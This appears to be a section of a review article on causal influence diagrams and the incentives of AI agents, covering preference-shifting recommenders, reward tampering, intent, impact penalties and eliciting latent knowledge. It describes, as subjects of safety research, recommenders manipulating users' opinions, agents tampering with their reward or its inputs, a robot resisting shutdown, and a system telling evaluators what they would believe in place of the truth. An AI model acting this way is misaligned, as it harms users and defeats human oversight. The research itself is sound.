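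In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues show how to estimate the missing preferences from records of what users saw and chose. They assume a known rule for how preferences lead to choices, under which users are more likely to pick items they value more. They train a neural network to infer a user's current preferences from past choices. Because nobody can observe preferences directly, they train it to infer ones that make the user's next choice likely. To forecast the effects of a different recommender, they simulate a choice from that recommender's posts, add it to the user's history, and repeat. This estimates the preferences the user would have had under, for example, randomly chosen posts. They can then use those preferences to score the posts the actual recommender showed.

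Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew. A recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 7.49 when judged by the preferences it had induced, but −1.09 when judged by the preferences users would have had if shown random posts. They then trained another recommender on the sum of three scores, based on users' current preferences, their initial preferences and those they would have had if shown random posts. It scored 5.28 and 4.57 on the same two measures. Training with the network's estimates gave similar scores of 5.48 and 4.43.

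The estimates were less reliable as a measure of harm. The network estimated the first recommender's −1.09 as 2.05, although it still ranked the two recommenders correctly. The method also depends on the assumed rule for choices, and real users' preferences may change in more complicated ways than the simulated ones did. Because the training objective includes engagement under current preferences, the recommender can still gain by changing them. The penalty weakens this control incentive, but removing the incentive would require dropping the engagement term and using only the hypothetical scores.

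### Reward tampering

The same analysis applies to an agent that can interfere with its own reward. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes changing the function that computes the reward from changing the information that function receives. If an agent's actions can alter the reward function, a directed path runs from the decision through that function to the reward, so the graph admits an instrumental control incentive on the function.

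Adding a penalty for tampering may not help, because the altered function might no longer include the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues therefore treat the reward function as another delicate variable. One existing remedy is to evaluate future outcomes with the current reward function, much as the redesigned recommender uses a frozen model of preferences. The agent then gains nothing by altering the function. It could still gain by feeding the function false information, such as by covering a camera, which needs a separate remedy. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues show that combining design principles can remove the incentive for both kinds of tampering.

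### Control incentives and intent

A recommender may have a control incentive on opinion without intending to polarise its users. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intent by a different test. Roughly, someone who takes an action intends an outcome if they would not have taken the action had it made no difference to that outcome.

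Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, object that the formal version of this definition lets an agent intend outcomes it does not believe it can influence. In their version, an agent intends an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would make the other action at least as good. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, he would still start the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car. A robot sent to fetch coffee, by contrast, intends every step its plan needs, which may include resisting anyone who tries to switch it off.

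In the polarising post example, opinion passes both tests, but the tests use different rows of the table. The test for a control incentive removes the polarising post's effect on opinion, which lowers that post's score from 1 to −1. The test for intent gives the inert post the same effect, which raises its score from 0 to 2. This is higher than the polarising post's score of 1, so the recommender shows the polarising post with the intention of changing the user's opinion.

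The tests can also disagree. Suppose a post earns two points directly but irritates the user, which subtracts one point, so that U = 2D − O, where O = D now stands for irritation. Showing the post is still optimal, with a score of 1. Removing the irritation would raise the score to 2, and because the definition requires only that the utility change, there is an instrumental control incentive on irritation. But guaranteeing the irritation would lower the inert post's score to −1, so the recommender does not intend to irritate anyone and only tolerates the irritation as a side effect that lowers its score.

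Intent also depends on what the agent believes. Ward and colleagues discuss a case from the philosophical literature in which Louis sets out to kill his uncle, loses control of his car on the way and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Hitting the pedestrian achieves what Louis wanted in a model of the actual world but not in a model of his beliefs, and he did not intend to kill anyone by losing control of the car. They therefore evaluate intent on a model of the agent's beliefs, whereas the analysis of control incentives uses a model of the environment as it is.

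Despite these differences, Ward and colleagues prove that intent has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive: a directed path from the decision to the utility through the variable. A graph with such a path cannot show whether the agent would use the variable as a means or put up with its unwanted effects, because that depends on the functions relating the variables.

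## Side effects, several decisions and the choice of diagram

An agent can change a variable without having any incentive to control it. Armstrong and Gorman (2021), in *Counterfactual control incentives*, raised this objection to the redesigned recommender, which scores posts by the clicks users would give if their opinions had not changed. Suppose we modify the earlier example so that users find the polarising post (D = 1) more appealing in itself than the inert one (D = 0). The score is then U = 2O + D, and the opinion O still equals D, so the polarising post scores 3 and the inert post 0. The redesign holds the opinion at 0, its value under the inert post, which leaves a score of D. The polarising post still scores higher, 1 to 0, so the recommender still picks it and the user's opinion still changes.

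In a reply to the post, Everitt and colleagues agreed that the lack of a control incentive does not make a variable safe from the agent's influence. So in the AAAI paper they added "instrumental" to the name, to distinguish controlling a variable as a means to reward from changing it as a side effect.

Koen Holtman, who works on similar designs, gave an example in a comment of what the redesign does achieve. A site suggests five posts in turn, and a user who doesn't click on one leaves. Users click on a cat post half the time. They click on a panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who does becomes a panda enthusiast and clicks on every later panda post. Five panda suggestions therefore bring an average of 5 × 0.4 = 2 clicks, and five cat suggestions about 0.97. The redesigned agent ignores the change of opinion, so it calculates only 0.66 clicks for the pandas and shows the cats. But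 Holtman added that if every available post changes opinions, the agent can't prevent the change by choosing among them.

### How a proxy can restore the manipulation

Armstrong replied that the danger went beyond side effects, because the agent can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the variable on purpose. In the post's example, a mobile game picks an opponent for each new player and earns money when the player buys a weapon. A longsword and a flashy, expensive mace are equally good, but a new player who loses to a skilled opponent using the mace comes to believe the mace is better and buys it. To remove the manipulation, the designer has the system predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed.

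The match also teaches the player something about using the weapon they saw. In the system's data, everyone who faced a mace both overrates maces and knows a little about using them, while nobody who faced a longsword does either. The system must now predict what a player who had learned about maces but did not overrate them would buy, and its data include no such player. A model in which the ranking causes mace sales fits all the data, as does one in which the knowledge causes them. The redesign works with the first model. With the second, the system predicts a mace sale even when the ranking is held fixed, so it keeps choosing opponents with maces.

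More data would not necessarily solve this. The few players who learn about maces without overrating them may be unusual in other ways. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who ignores the weapons' power and buys the mace for its looks. The system would then choose everyone's opponent based on what artists do.

The example does not contradict the criterion for instrumental control incentives, since the ranking has no path to the redesigned score. But the designer cannot use the criterion to check whether the system has learned to compute the intended score. Holtman suggested holding the player's knowledge fixed too. Each additional variable held fixed makes the system worse at raising purchases, and with enough of them fixed, it could do no better than picking opponents at random.

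### Impact incentives

The 2025 version of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds a concept that covers side effects. It compares the optimal policies with a baseline policy π₀, such as always showing inert posts. Let X_π(ε) be the value of X under policy π when the noise is ε, let δ measure the distance between two values, and let c be a threshold. There is an *impact incentive* on X if, for every optimal policy π, some setting of the noise gives

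δ(X_π(ε), X_π₀(ε)) > c

In the redesigned example, the only optimal policy moves the opinion from 0 to 1, so there is an impact incentive on opinion relative to the inert post for any threshold below 1, but not relative to a baseline that always shows the polarising post.

A diagram with one decision admits an impact incentive on X if and only if X and at least one utility node are both descendants of the decision. No policy can affect X if it is not a descendant. If no utility node is a descendant, every policy is optimal, including the baseline, which has no impact. The completeness proof again uses a model in which the decision is 0 or 1 and the variables along the paths to X and to the utility node copy it. The optimal decision is 1, which gives X a different value than a baseline that always picks 0.

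X no longer needs a path to the utility, so this criterion excludes much less than the one for instrumental control. For the recommender, it rules out an impact on the user's original opinions, which precede the posts, but it doesn't rule out an impact on anything the posts can affect.

### Penalising impact

A designer can discourage side effects by subtracting a penalty for moving X away from its baseline value. In the example, a penalty of 2|O| changes the score to D − 2|O|. The polarising post then scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the inert post 0, so the recommender shows the inert post and the opinion stays where it was. A penalty of 0.5|O| would be too small, because the polarising post would still score 0.5 and the recommender would show it.

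The penalty gives the agent a reason to care about the user's opinion, which the earlier redesign had removed. If the agent still shows the inert post but the opinion is set to what it would be under the polarising one, the score falls from 0 to −2. Opinion therefore now has an instrumental control incentive, and the agent controls it to keep it unchanged.

The better remedy depends on what the designer objects to. If the designer is worried about deliberate manipulation, Carey and colleagues recommend a path-specific objective, which ignores effects through the delicate variable. Users can then still discover new interests and change their preferences. An impact penalty is better when the designer knows what value the variable should have and wants to prevent any drift from it. Their example is a recommender that should protect users from political extremism by suppressing extremist material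 from content creators, even though the recommender has no incentive to radicalise anyone.

That example works only with a suitable baseline. If the baseline is what users would have believed had the recommender shown inert posts, the agent is not penalized for extremism that creators would have spread anyway through other channels. If the baseline is the users' opinions at the start, the agent has a reason to counteract those channels, but also any changes that users would welcome. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post from DeepMind's safety researchers, reports that two penalties measured from the starting state produced such interference in a simulated sushi restaurant. Another option is to compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. As Flo explains in a summary for the Alignment Newsletter, this removes the reason to interfere, but it ignores delayed effects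 and gives the agent no reason to undo them once they are under way.

A penalty for individual changes also requires knowing what each user would have believed under the baseline, which nobody can observe. Carey and colleagues point out that a designer can avoid this by comparing the distribution of opinions under the two policies, since experiments can measure both. However, this comparison can't detect changes that cancel out. If a recommender turned half its users from left to right and the other half from right to left, the distribution would stay the same even though every user had changed sides.

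### What counts as the agent

Whether a diagram shows an instrumental control incentive can depend on where the person drawing it places the boundary of the agent. Carey and colleagues show this with an example they credit to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. A Q-learner learns to estimate the reward q(s, d) that follows decision d in state s, and then picks the decision with the highest estimate. Suppose its decision affects the next state of its environment, which determines the reward.

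If the agent is the whole learner and its utility is the reward, a path runs from the decision through the next state to the utility, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on that state. But one could also treat only the part that picks the decision as the agent, with the estimate q(s, d) as its utility. Because that estimate takes only the present state and the decision as inputs, the next state has no path to the utility, and any change to it counts as a side effect.

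Let the next state equal the decision, which is 0 or 1, and let the reward equal the next state. The learner picks 1 in both diagrams. Forcing the next state to 0 would lower the reward from 1 to 0 but leave the estimate at 1, so the incentive is present in one diagram and absent from the other, although both describe the same learner. The learner's influence on the next state may be equally tuned to the reward in both. The estimate reflects the value of reaching that state because the learner trained on rewards that depended on it, much as knowledge of maces stood in for the ranking of weapons.

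"Discovering Agents", by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, offers a more principled way to draw the boundary. It treats a system as an agent if the system would adapt its policy when its actions affected the world differently. By this standard, the learner together with its training looks like the agent, because retraining the learner in a changed environment would change its estimates and hence its decisions. The answer still depends on which parts of the system the modeller treats as ordinary variables and which as the mechanisms that determine them. Carey and colleagues consider that dependence an open problem.

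### Two agents with the same incentives

Even when everyone agrees on the diagram, training may produce any of several agents that do equally well on the objective. This matters when developers train an AI system to report honestly what it believes about latent variables, meaning those the developers cannot observe. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) uses causal influence diagrams to study this case. Feedback cannot depend directly on a latent variable, so the diagram has no arrow from that variable to the training utility.

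One example is a drone with a camera and a laser scanner. Its operators receive both feeds but cannot interpret the scanner's cloud of points, so the drone may be much better than they are at estimating an object's size and distance. Suppose its developers train it to answer questions and reward only correct answers. An honest system would report its best guess, but another system might report whatever the human evaluators would judge to be true. Both systems earn full reward as long as the evaluators are right during training, and their answers differ only when someone asks about an object that the evaluators would misjudge.

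Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback is correct. The theorem applies to systems that are *robustly capable*, meaning they choose an optimal policy under every change in the distribution of the variables, so better performance does not solve the problem. A diagram of the training objective can therefore show what the objective rewards, but not necessarily how the trained system will behave outside training.

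### Several decisions

The criteria so far assume a single decision. With more than one, an incentive at one decision can depend on what the agent does at the others. Carey and colleagues illustrate this with a lock whose combination is 9–9. The agent gets a reward of 1 if both digits are right and 0 otherwise. If the agent has set the first digit to 9, there is an instrumental control incentive on the second digit, because the reward depends on it. If the first digit is 8, the lock stays shut whatever the agent does next, so there is no such incentive.

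They therefore distinguish incentives that exist under all policies, all optimal policies, at least one optimal policy, or at least one policy of any kind. Each condition implies the next. In the lock, the incentive on the second digit exists under all optimal policies but not under all policies.

The single-decision criteria can still rule out all four. The test for one decision replaces every other decision with a chance node, whose function can be anything, including any rule the agent might have followed there. If the graph excludes the incentive whatever those functions are, no policy at the other decisions can create it. This works for response, instrumental control and impact incentives.

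The test can fail to exclude things that a more specific analysis would exclude. Suppose an agent hides a key in one of two drawers on Monday and opens one drawer on Tuesday. The agent can plan to use the left drawer on both days, so remembering where it put the key is worth nothing. If a coin toss had decided where the key went, remembering the drawer would raise the chance of finding the key from 0.5 to 1.

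### Information and memory

In 2022, Chris van Merwijk and colleagues proved a complete criterion for value of information in *soluble* diagrams with several decisions. In a soluble diagram, the agent has, at each decision, all the useful information from its earlier decisions and observations. A nonrequisite observation is worthless in these diagrams, as it is in diagrams with one decision. If every observation in the diagram is requisite, each one that is not itself a decision is material in some model.

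Proving this took more than repeating the single-decision argument. Suppose an agent sees how a coin landed on Monday and writes down 0 or 1. On Tuesday it sees both the coin and its note, and it earns a point for saying correctly which side is up. Seeing the coin on Monday doesn't help the agent earn the point, because it can see the coin again when it answers.

The proof makes seeing the coin on Monday useful by adding two hidden random bits, at positions 0 and 1. The note determines which bit the agent sees on Tuesday. The agent must then report a position and a bit. It gets one point if the position matches the coin and another if the bit matches the one hidden at that position. It can be sure of both points only if its note matched the coin. If it sees the coin on Monday, it can always get 2 points. If it doesn't, the note matches only half the time, and otherwise the agent has to guess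 one of the answers, so its highest possible expected score is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75.

The theorem doesn't cover agents that forget things. For example, an agent might see a coin flip on Monday and have to report the result on Tuesday, when it remembers only what it did on Monday. It can use Monday's action to record the result, so remembering that action raises its expected utility by 0.5. Existing criteria did not settle even this simple graph. Lee and Bareinboim's 2020 criterion covers forgetful agents and excludes more than the single-decision tests, but nobody has proved it complete. Carey, Sanghack Lee and Robin Evans have since shown that one of its conditions is necessary across a wide class of graphs.

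The remaining conditions are harder because an agent can pass information to itself in unexpected ways. In one of the paper's constructions, two intermediate decisions only had to pass a message along. The agent could encode a missing bit in whether the two decisions agreed, recover it later, and do as well as if it had observed the bit directly.

Benthall and Lujan (2026), in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*, extend the underlying models to decisions that recur over time. They also model how an agent forms memories, so the agent can have limited memory or lose utility by thinking. Their models can be split into parts that are solved separately. For example, if a consumer lives for two periods, savings are the only link between the periods, so one can work out the best second-period spending for each level of savings and then choose how much to save. So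 far, their framework covers only a single agent.

### Other agents who respond

When another agent in the environment also acts strategically, the single-agent criteria can wrongly admit an incentive or wrongly rule one out. Treating a rival as part of the environment allows it to behave in any way. If the rival pursues its own interests, it will never behave in some of those ways, so an incentive that the graph admits may be impossible.

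The opposite error, leaving out an influence that exists, is more serious because a graph can establish only that an incentive is absent, and a missing path can make that conclusion wrong. For example, a bank might decide on loans after seeing whether each applicant has taken a course in managing money. The course comes before the decision, so the diagram has no path from the decision to the course, and the criterion rules out an instrumental control incentive on the course. But if applicants know the bank's lending rule, the bank can get more of them to take the course by favouring those who have. The bank's policy then affects who takes the course, although no individual decision does. Carey and colleagues warn of such hidden pathways. Lewis Hammond and colleagues formalised causal diagrams with several agents in 2023, but a full analysis of incentives in them remains to be done.

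### What the designer has to know

The criteria are most useful when the designer knows which variables affect which but not by how much. Designers are often in this position when the arrows follow from their own choices, such as what the system observes and what it is rewarded for. If they know less than this, they have no reliable graph to analyse. A designer with a lot of experimental data may not need a graph, since properties such as fairness could be measured directly. Some situations also have no fixed graph, because early events determine which later events and dependencies exist. Carey and colleagues suggest that criteria for probability trees, which branch at each event, might cover such situations.

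A graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is. A recommender that gains a thousandth of a click from polarising a user has the same diagram as one that gains a thousand clicks. No one knows how often an incentive is present when the graph allows it, either. Carey and colleagues suggest that an argument like Meek's for d-separation might settle this, but they have not proved such a result.

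Measuring the strength of an incentive is difficult because the definitions compare what happened with what would have happened to the same person under the same noise. Carey hopes that some of the causal information could come from the AI system itself. Jonathan Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that performs well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned the environment's causal structure. But real systems are not that general, and what they have learned is spread over many weights. The theorem also covers only the effects of interventions. As with the two models of the lawn, these effects do not determine what would have happened in a particular case.

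Carey thinks these demands may explain why only a handful of experiments have used the incentive concepts. For future work, Carey advises starting from a safety problem, such as keeping a system under human control, and using incentive concepts where the problem calls for them.
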